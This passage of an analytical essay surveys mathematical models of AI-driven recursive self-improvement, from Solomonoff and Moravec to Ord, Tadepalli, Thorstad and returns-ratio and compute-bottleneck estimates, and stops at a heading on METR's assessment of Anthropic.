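The first equation means the community grows by whatever computing power people buy. The second means a bigger community improves computers faster. Solomonoff chose k so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. If s = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have, and c goes to infinity in four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long because computing gets cheaper so quickly.

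Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity was very likely before then, and compared it to presenting relativity, cars, nuclear power, lasers and computers to humanity in a single year. He also identified a weakness in his model, which assumes that an unchanging group of scientists can keep making computing cheaper at a constant percentage rate. For technologies nobody had yet discovered, that assumption rested on "a faith based on performance of the past".

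The roboticist Hans Moravec tested how optimistic the assumptions must be for growth to be singular. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If computers then produce the knowledge, growth is singular, and it stays singular if people keep contributing at a steady pace. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. When speed was only proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential rather than singular. When total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, because better knowledge gave the world both faster computers and more of them, growth was singular again.

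Four years later he located the boundary more precisely. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation in which x grows at a rate of x raised to some power. Any power above 1 gives a singularity, however slightly above. If the power is 1 + 1/n and x starts at 1, then

x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ,

which goes to infinity at t = n. With a power of 2, the singularity comes at t = 1. With a power of 1.01, it comes at t = 100, and for a long time the curve looks almost like an exponential. At t = 10 the exponential has grown about 22,000-fold and its rival about 38,000-fold. Someone with rough measurements up to that point could easily fail to tell a process heading for infinity from one that isn't.

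### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the same feedback without tying it to computer chips. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the book's chapter on the speed of an explosion, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how difficult it is to make progress. Predicting growth from the equation requires specifying how both change. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If difficulty stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If difficulty rises in proportion to I, the two cancel, and intelligence increases by the same amount every year. If difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate is proportional to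 I², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom calls a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6* finds his case for the faster speeds weak. His main reasons for expecting AI to be easy to improve at that stage include spare computers and unread text that a new system could suddenly exploit, but these are one-off gains, and developers may have used them up already. The case for a fast transition therefore depends on an enormous increase in the effort put into improving the system.

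Most recent models make that growth explicit with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe human research:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI, it usually measures how much work an AI system gets done with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labor.
- δ is how productive each researcher is. It sets the overall pace.
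- λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.
- β is greater than 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.3, then each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate 19% lower than before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. Like Bostrom's formula, this is effort divided by difficulty, but with a specific function for each.

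If the number of human researchers stays constant, growth in A keeps slowing forever. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by pointing out that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had also been growing exponentially.

AI researchers are different because research can increase their number directly. If C is the computing power available to run them and A is how much work each unit of it does, then the amount of AI labor is L = CA. This assumes that AI does all the research and does it as well as people would. Putting CA in place of L gives

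dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

A now appears with the exponent p = 1 + λ − β. If C stays constant, the equation has the form Moravec solved, so growth is singular when p is above 1, exponential when p equals 1 and slower than exponential when p is below 1. Since p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, many researchers look at the returns ratio r = λ/β instead and ask whether it is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, so his r and theirs are different numbers with the same threshold.)

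When A doubles, further ideas become harder to find, so the research workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the percentage growth rate steady. An AI workforce doubles whenever A doubles. If r is 2, steady growth needs a workforce only 1.4 times as big, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.75, steady growth needs a workforce 2.5 times as big, so growth slows.

### Two cases with the same number of computers

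Take λ = 0.6 and hold C constant. With β = 0.3, p is 1.3, and each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into

1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 years.

With β = 0.8, p is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the last. The figures below come from the unrounded ratios:

| Doubling | Length if β = 0.3 | Time since the start | Length if β = 0.8 | Time since the start |
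|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 9.7 months | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 3.4 years | 1.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 | 1.8 months | 4.7 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 1 week | 5.2 years | 14 years | 101 years |

In both cases, AI improves AI and progress never stops. A reaches about a million times its starting value after 20 doublings, which take five years in one case and a century in the other. After two doublings, the two cases differ by only about four months.

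Solomonoff's doublings, each taking half as long as the last, fit the same equation with λ = 1 (nobody duplicates anyone's work) and β = 0 (ideas never get harder to find). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses very uncertain estimates from past AI research to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

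In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord showed in August 2026 that this comes from the way economists write the equation, with A raised to a power, and isn't true in general. His simplest counterexample is

dA/dt = A ln A.

Here the percentage growth rate of A is ln A, the natural logarithm of A, so it rises as A grows. But ln A grows only exponentially, so both it and A remain finite at every date. If A starts at about 2.7 and t is in years, A passes 1,600 after two years, 500 million after three and 10²³ after four.

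The lengths of the doublings show why. Under this equation, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The doublings get shorter and shorter, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is always time for only finitely many of them. For a singularity, the doubling times have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

| Rate of growth of A | How long doublings take | Kind of growth |
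|---|---|---|
| √A | Each about 1.4 times the last | Slower than exponential |
| A | All the same | Exponential |
| A ln A | Roughly proportional to 1/n | Super-exponential, not singular |
| A (ln A)² | Roughly proportional to 1/n² | Singular |
| A² | Each half the last | Singular |

Moravec had found much the same in 2003. The singularity disappeared when his model used one logarithm and returned when he squared the logarithm. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred the version with one logarithm, because he didn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

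Ord suggests how the equation might arise. If AI researchers learn from each other's results, each could become slightly more productive as their number, A, rises. If each one's productivity is proportional to ln A, total progress is proportional to A ln A. But duplicated work or harder ideas could easily outweigh such a weak effect, and Ord admits that it would matter little if it were the only route to super-exponential growth without a singularity.

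Still, it shows that a rising growth rate isn't enough evidence of a coming singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, many people would think a singularity had begun. But if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and would never reach infinity. Growth that fast would still be cause for concern, because the measure would pass a thousand times its starting value within a year.

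### Improvement that comes in steps

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better at research every instant and immediately used the gain. Real AI development comes in steps, because developers have to train, test and deploy a model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 meters away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps. A listener hardly notices such short steps, but the steps in AI development can take months or years.

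Steps make a big difference. Take the singular equation dA/dt = A² and start with A = 1. In the continuous version, A goes to infinity after one year. Now suppose that an AI at level A takes a year to produce a successor at level A + A². The levels are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

After one year, when the continuous model has reached infinity, A is 2. The later steps are enormous, but each adds a finite amount and only one comes each year, so A is always finite. However fast the steps grow, singular growth is impossible if each step takes a fixed amount of time.

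It becomes possible only if the steps get shorter. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time: how long it takes to go once round the loop, from one system to its improved successor. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains in A from each generation. His theorem, which earlier ruled out a singularity for gains that keep halving, is that growth is singular if and only if

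- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows past every finite number.

To prove this, suppose first that the times have no finite total. Then only finitely many generations happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If instead the gains have a finite total, A can't exceed its starting value plus that total, even after infinitely many generations. But if the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many generations happen before a fixed date, and before that date A passes every finite level.

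Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, but the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Starting from A = 1, with a first generation of one year, A passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in a little over two years. Growth is still not singular, because the generation times have no finite total. In the second, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, but the generation times shrink slightly faster than in the first case, as 1/n^1.01. They add up to about 100.6 years, so growth is singular.

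The second case also shows that the classification is of little use for predicting the near future. A year before the singularity, the system would have gone through about 10²⁰⁰ generations, but A would have risen by only about 460. For practical purposes, the process without a singularity is far more explosive. The theorem describes behavior in the limit, which no real process reaches.

People who track AI usually talk about doubling times, which can hide whether new generations are arriving faster or each one is a bigger improvement. Suppose a new model comes out every year, and successive models multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. A doubles once in the first year, then two, four and eight times in the years that follow, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to six, three and one and a half. This pattern looks like Solomonoff's model, but the generation time is still a year, so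 there is no singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Why the steps can't keep getting shorter

Self-improvement loops vary widely in how long each generation takes. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while designing a better pretraining process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. But that software is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. He thinks AI could greatly shorten each loop, but that each has a minimum time.

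Setting a minimum time per generation changes the first of the two cases above. Each doubling of A counts as one generation, the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If no generation can take less than a month, the process reaches that minimum after 12 doublings, or about 4.9 years, and A then doubles every month. At 5.3 years, when A becomes infinite in the original model, it is only about 130,000 times its starting value. It then grows about 4,000-fold a year for as long as the doublings continue, so growth is still explosive, but A never becomes infinite.

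Ord thinks a sequence like this is quite plausible, and he divides it into phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at roughly the pace people are used to.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate itself rises. This is the super-exponential phase.
3. The generation time stops falling. A grows exponentially again, but at the speed of machines.
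4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The last phase follows a logistic curve, the S-shape of a population that fills its habitat. Its equation is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. While A is 1% of K, the bracket is 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. When A is half of K, the percentage growth rate has halved, and as A gets close to K it falls toward zero. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, applies the same curve to knowledge. If there are only finitely many useful facts about nature, discovery could speed up at first and then slow down as they run out. On that view, the singularity would just be the steepest part of the curve.

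Ord lists several possible ceilings, which could be very far apart. One is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner can't predict a chaotic system far ahead or win a game from a hopeless position. A lower one is what an AI can do with the energy of a single star. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of that, and the best possible neural network might be a poor way to use the chip. So two explosions that started from different designs could level off at different heights. (The equation that Jones used can't show any of this. It makes ideas harder to find but never lets them run out.)

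An intelligence explosion that levels off could still matter a great deal. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up again, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Why a model can be useful if it predicts infinity

Hardly anyone who studies these models expects a real-world quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". One is progress that reaches infinity in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that computers can run only so fast.

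Some economists reject such equations for this reason. Sandberg describes a 2007 paper that counted a theory of knowledge as plausible only if knowledge neither became infinite in finite time nor started from zero at some past date. When knowledge grows at a rate equal to a constant times a power of itself, only exponential growth passes both tests. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't have to hold for all time. An equation can be accurate for a long while and then stop applying because of something it left out, and an approaching infinity is a sign that this must happen.

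In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled human population growth over the very long run with a feedback like the one between A and L. More people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so the growth rate rises with the population. His equations have a singularity, and they fit much of a million years of history fairly well, but in the 1970s population growth fell below the model's curve. The model helps explain why growth sped up for so long, but treating its singularity as a forecast of infinite population would have been a serious mistake.

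Models of AI could fail in a similar way, and perhaps earlier. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have tested equations of this kind on technologies and economies growing by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve much higher growth rates, for which nobody has data. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement of returns over a limited period, including in today's AI research, can prove or rule out singular growth, because that depends on how the returns behave at levels nobody has reached. A returns ratio above 1 is some evidence that growth will speed up for a while, but much weaker evidence about how long the speed-up will last.

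### More researchers or better ones

The standard model also leaves out gains in intelligence, which is a problem long before growth becomes infinite. When A measures how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power, doubling A gives twice as many AI researchers, or the same researchers working twice as fast, but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord says this models an "efficiency explosion", or a labor explosion, and that an intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model.

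He suggests that the model might serve as a lower bound, since AI systems could also put some effort into becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more useful. This is reasonable once AI can do every part of the research as well as people can. Before then, more AI researchers might not help with the parts that none of them can do.

One could instead let A measure capability, but the equation takes an amount of labor, so this requires deciding how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, gains in capability could add much more effective labor than this assumption implies, and growth would speed up more easily than the standard model predicts.

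Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Efficiency is how much an AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. The standard model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his model, research consists of many different tasks, and a lot of progress on one only partly makes up for a lack of progress on another.

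Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers. If AI can do half of their tasks, the people can concentrate on the other half. Even if the AI is infinitely efficient, the tasks that only people can do limit the company's research output. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses in his calculations, output can rise to at most about six times what the people would produce alone.

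Capability alone doesn't help for long either. Suppose the company's computers can do as much work as 9,000 researchers. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the company gets the full benefit of all 10,000 researchers, human and AI. Teaching the AI to do the remaining tasks adds nothing, because it only spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

A self-sustaining speed-up with a fixed number of people and computers therefore has two conditions. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks falls. Let σ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how easily work on one task can stand in for work on another. Tadepalli proves that growth keeps speeding up only if

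λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

If efficiency rises in step with A, so that η = 1, the first condition is the familiar one that r is above 1. The second condition is new and can reverse the result. In the earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2, so the standard model gives a singularity. With σ = 0.61, the figure Tadepalli uses, the second condition also requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink by at least about 13% each time A doubles. If it shrank by only 7%, growth would eventually slow down.

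## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Most people who doubt runaway self-improvement think that research would get too hard, or that something researchers need would run out. Thorstad makes a detailed case for this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

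### How much evidence the claim needs

Thorstad thinks this kind of growth is so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence for it. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. As a warning, Thorstad cites a 1960 model that predicted that the world population, now a little over eight billion, would be infinite by 2026.

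Defenders reply that growth has accelerated before. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that the human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, argues that the world economy has followed a similar pattern over the long run, so it isn't extraordinary to expect further acceleration. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper disputes this history, arguing that economies jumped from one steady growth rate to a higher one rather than growing at a rate that kept rising.

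The historical record makes acceleration seem less strange. But past acceleration took centuries and involved the whole world, so it is weak evidence that one technology could have the same effect in a few years.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Using AI to do the research wouldn't avoid this problem, because it comes from the shrinking supply of easy discoveries.

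His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

That sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion, but the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. A doubling every two years makes about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years. Since 1.144^21.5 is about 18, the effort needed rose by roughly 14% with each doubling. Now suppose that AI did all the research. If chips became twice as good, the same number of them could run twice as many AI researchers, when only 14% more were needed to keep up the pace. In terms of the returns ratio r,

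2^(1/r) = 1.144, so r ≈ 5.

This is far above the threshold of 1. Davidson and colleagues also start from a figure of about 5 for chip technology, measured as computing power per dollar. They lower it to 3 because they assume human thinking makes up only 60% of what goes into chip research. They then double it because better chips let developers train more capable models, and lower the result to about 4 because the easiest ideas are gone.

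Thorstad is right that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. But the number of AI researchers would grow over those rounds too, and in chip research it would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work. The weaker part of this reply is its assumption that AI could do all the work. Chip research also needs laboratories and expensive machines, which AI researchers can't replace with more thinking.

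### Chalmers's and Bostrom's positive cases

Thorstad also uses diminishing returns against the two best-known arguments for an explosion. One is Chalmers's, which relies on the difference between Turing and an average person to support his proportionality thesis. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, when diminishing returns were least likely to show. Measurements taken over years of later research would be better evidence, and the estimates of r are an attempt to provide them.

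Bostrom gave several reasons to think AI would be easy to improve once it reached about human level. Thorstad accepts that some of these improvements could happen, such as simplifying an emulated brain or having an AI read the whole Library of Congress. But he sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. He thinks other suggestions, such as a single clever insight that leads straight to superintelligence, restate the hope without adding evidence. Bostrom could reply that one-off gains only have to last until AI does most of the design work, because research effort would then rise with AI's ability. Even then, returns would have to stay high afterward.

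Bostrom also argued from history, supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. If so, under his equation, a system that improved itself would gain intelligence at a rate proportional to the square of its current intelligence. Thorstad points out that research effort actually rose 18-fold.

Thorstad is right about the history, but the correction makes less difference than he suggests. If the variable I measures hardware, and twice the hardware can do twice as much research, the corrected exponent is about 1.8 instead of 2, which still gives singular growth. His conclusion that Bostrom's model wouldn't even produce exponential growth depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Even if that claim is true, more hardware could run more AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent.

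### The returns ratio for AI software

Chips take years to design and manufacture, so the fastest possible explosion would come from software alone, with AI finding better ways to train and run AI on existing computers. Whether this progress would speed up depends on r for software, which is much harder to estimate.

The simplest method is to divide one growth rate by another. If research effort grows by 20% a year and the software's efficiency by 30%, r is 30/20 = 1.5. But this is only reliable once growth has settled at a steady rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that for computer chess it probably gives a figure well above the true one. They used statistical methods to estimate the returns in five areas of software. The table combines their ranges with the central values that Davidson and colleagues report from Epoch AI's work:

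| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Three of the four ranges include values above and below 1. Only the logic solvers are clearly above 1, and the estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes these results as returns of about 1.25, which leaves out how much they vary.

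One reason for the uncertainty is that research effort is hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues found remarkably weak evidence that their measure of research had any substantial effect on productivity. If the measure of effort is wrong, the ratio will be wrong too.

Most of the figures also describe efficiency, which means doing the same task with less computing power. AI research gives models new abilities too, and Davidson and colleagues think that counting these would raise r significantly. But researchers had increasing computing power for experiments during the period. If that caused some of the progress, adding researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the figures imply. Nobody has measured either effect well, so the size of both adjustments is largely a matter of judgment.

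After making them, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reviewed the evidence and, as Davidson and colleagues report, considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable. These ranges cover completely different futures. Suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, the number of computers is fixed, λ is 0.6 and r never changes:

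| Returns ratio r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 274 years | 590 years |
| 1.2 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 3.6 | 24 days | 3.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Under Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, progress speeds up, but fairly gently at first. They thought that once AI had taken over AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

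Newer estimates are somewhat higher. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues cited work by Ho and Whitfill that found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They concluded that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but added that the data are limited and the models simplified. The estimates make acceleration more likely than not under the strong assumption that AI can do all the research and computing power isn't a bottleneck.

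Even then, acceleration wouldn't last forever. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any field, as the field approaches some physical limit.

### When researchers have to wait for computers

Thorstad next objects that one slow part can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up only the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, even if those steps become instant. He thinks AI research will have similar bottlenecks, since building chip factories and generating electricity can't become thousands of times faster overnight.

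In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader replies that intelligent problem-solvers find ways around bottlenecks. Another adds that researchers who are short of data, for example, can develop algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to produce more data. These are good examples, but whether they generalize depends on how easily one input can replace another.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labor. In the simplest case with an elasticity of one half and equal weights, research output is

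2 / (1/K + 1/L).

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. With unlimited researchers, 1/L goes to zero and output reaches only 2. The difference from higher elasticities is large:

| Research labor | Elasticity ½ | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

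How much extra researchers can raise output also depends on the weights. If computing power had a weight of only 1%, unlimited researchers could multiply output by 100 even with an elasticity of one half. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration with a fixed number of computers but still allows a large temporary speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company tends to use more computing per employee, and the size of the shift shows how easily one replaces the other. If relative wages double, computing per employee should rise fourfold with an elasticity of 2, but only by 41% with an elasticity of 0.5.

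The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power was 2.58, which would mean that labor can easily replace computing power. The second was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates use the same companies and years, but the first counts raw computing power and the second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models. If a company gets 100 times as much computing power for research, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much to train, the first measure rises 100-fold and the second stays the same.

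The right measure depends on whether small experiments give reliable information about large models. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed saving wouldn't change the result. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the bottleneck would keep easing.

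The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate also depends on how they calculated computing prices. When they used another method, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

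The elasticity also changes how large r has to be for growth to keep accelerating. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If it is exactly 1, with equal weights, r has to exceed 2, which is at the top of Eth and Davidson's range. If it is below 1, growth could keep accelerating on a fixed number of computers only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

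### Progress that depends on scale

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats three uses of computing power as separate possible bottlenecks in research: running AI researchers, running their experiments and training new models. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues published evidence that the computing power used for training matters more than researchers had assumed.

Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and added estimates for others, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement. They traced much of the rest to changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

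A new design might halve the computing power needed for a small training run, cut it to a quarter for a run ten times larger, and cut it to an eighth for one a hundred times larger. AI researchers could invent such a design without new computers, but they would get only the saving available at their current scale until they had more chips. If past efficiency gains depended on scale in this way, they would overstate what software research can achieve by itself.

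Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* leaves unclear whether an intelligence explosion is more or less likely than earlier analyses suggested. Accounting for the dependence of software progress on scale, which some of them ignored, makes an explosion look less likely. But some also underestimated how fast software had been improving, and correcting that makes an explosion look more likely. Epoch considers the evidence for a computing bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

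### One system or a whole economy

Even if AI research sped up enormously, one AI system might not get far ahead of all the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve itself from modest ability to superintelligence so fast that nobody else could catch up. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to language, science and control of the planet.

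Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by different people and firms, who copy, buy and build on each other's work. He imagined a company that made tools for improving its own tools, whose pitch to investors would resemble the argument for an intelligence explosion. Real companies of this kind don't take over the world, because each depends on thousands of tools and ideas from outside and so grows only a little faster than the economy around it. He expected AI, too, to need more accumulated knowledge than any single project could produce.

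Gundlach's results partly support both sides. They suggest that one big idea, the transformer, mattered far more than most small ones, which counts against Hanson's view of innovation. But Google researchers published that idea in 2017 and competitors soon used it, so it didn't put Google far ahead. That outcome is much closer to what Hanson expected. A company could still get far ahead if it kept its best methods, and the AI that found them, to itself.

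His argument is also weakest for an explosion in software alone. A company with enough computers and capable AI researchers might need very little from the rest of the economy for a while. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that power could then concentrate in a few companies or countries before most people knew what was happening.

Hanson's reply allows for acceleration. He thought intelligent machines might make the world economy double in weeks or months. That would be an explosion, but it would involve many firms and machines trading with each other, with no single system in charge.

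### What would stop acceleration and what would delay it

If r for software is below 1, a software-only explosion never starts. It also never starts if experiments are essential and the number of computers is fixed, although progress speeds up temporarily.

Neither obstacle would necessarily stop a slower explosion that also included hardware. AI could design better chips, and robots could eventually build the factories. Davidson and colleagues add up the returns ratios of these loops, so software with a ratio of 0.8 and chip technology with a ratio of 0.5 would together pass the threshold. In what they call a rough research note, they estimate about a 50% chance of sustained acceleration from software alone, 75% from software and chip technology together, and 90% once AI and robots also produce the chips. These figures leave out regulation and other human decisions. A shortage of computing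 power might delay acceleration until more factories are built.

Work that only people can do now would stop acceleration only if AI took it over too slowly. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation can trigger an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. Tadepalli deliberately left shortages of computing power for training and experiments out of the proven conditions, so a company could meet those conditions and its progress could still stall.

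Training a new model from scratch takes months, which Eth and Davidson consider a separate obstacle. They think developers might get around it, for example by using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run instead of making the model more capable. This would slow the early stages without stopping them.

Physical tests could cause a longer delay. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated researchers who had to test ideas one at a time. Greater intelligence helped them choose what to test but didn't make the tests faster. Even a researcher who always chose the best available idea needed about 9 units of time when a test took 1 unit, and 902 when it took 100. The simulation assumes, rather than demonstrates, that intelligence can't shorten a test, but it shows why progress in software, where tests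 can be very quick, could accelerate long before progress in medicine or manufacturing.

Physical limits are the only obstacle certain to stop acceleration eventually. Thorstad's example is again the chip industry, where the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips overheat. So exponential improvement can end even after it has continued for a long time. But software can improve without smaller transistors, and a limit on one way of improving AI doesn't show how far the others could go.

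In the discussion under *Summary*, a reader asked why acceleration would have to last, since a few days might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would be like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but wasn't a break in history. That is right if the burst ends near the human level, but if it ends far above, people would be living with superintelligent machines after the acceleration stopped.

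## What measurements inside AI companies show

Outsiders can't see the leading AI companies' best models or how much research went into them, so attempts to measure the feedback loop have mostly relied on older public data. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine a large amount of its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its own use of AI is probably the main reason.

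### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

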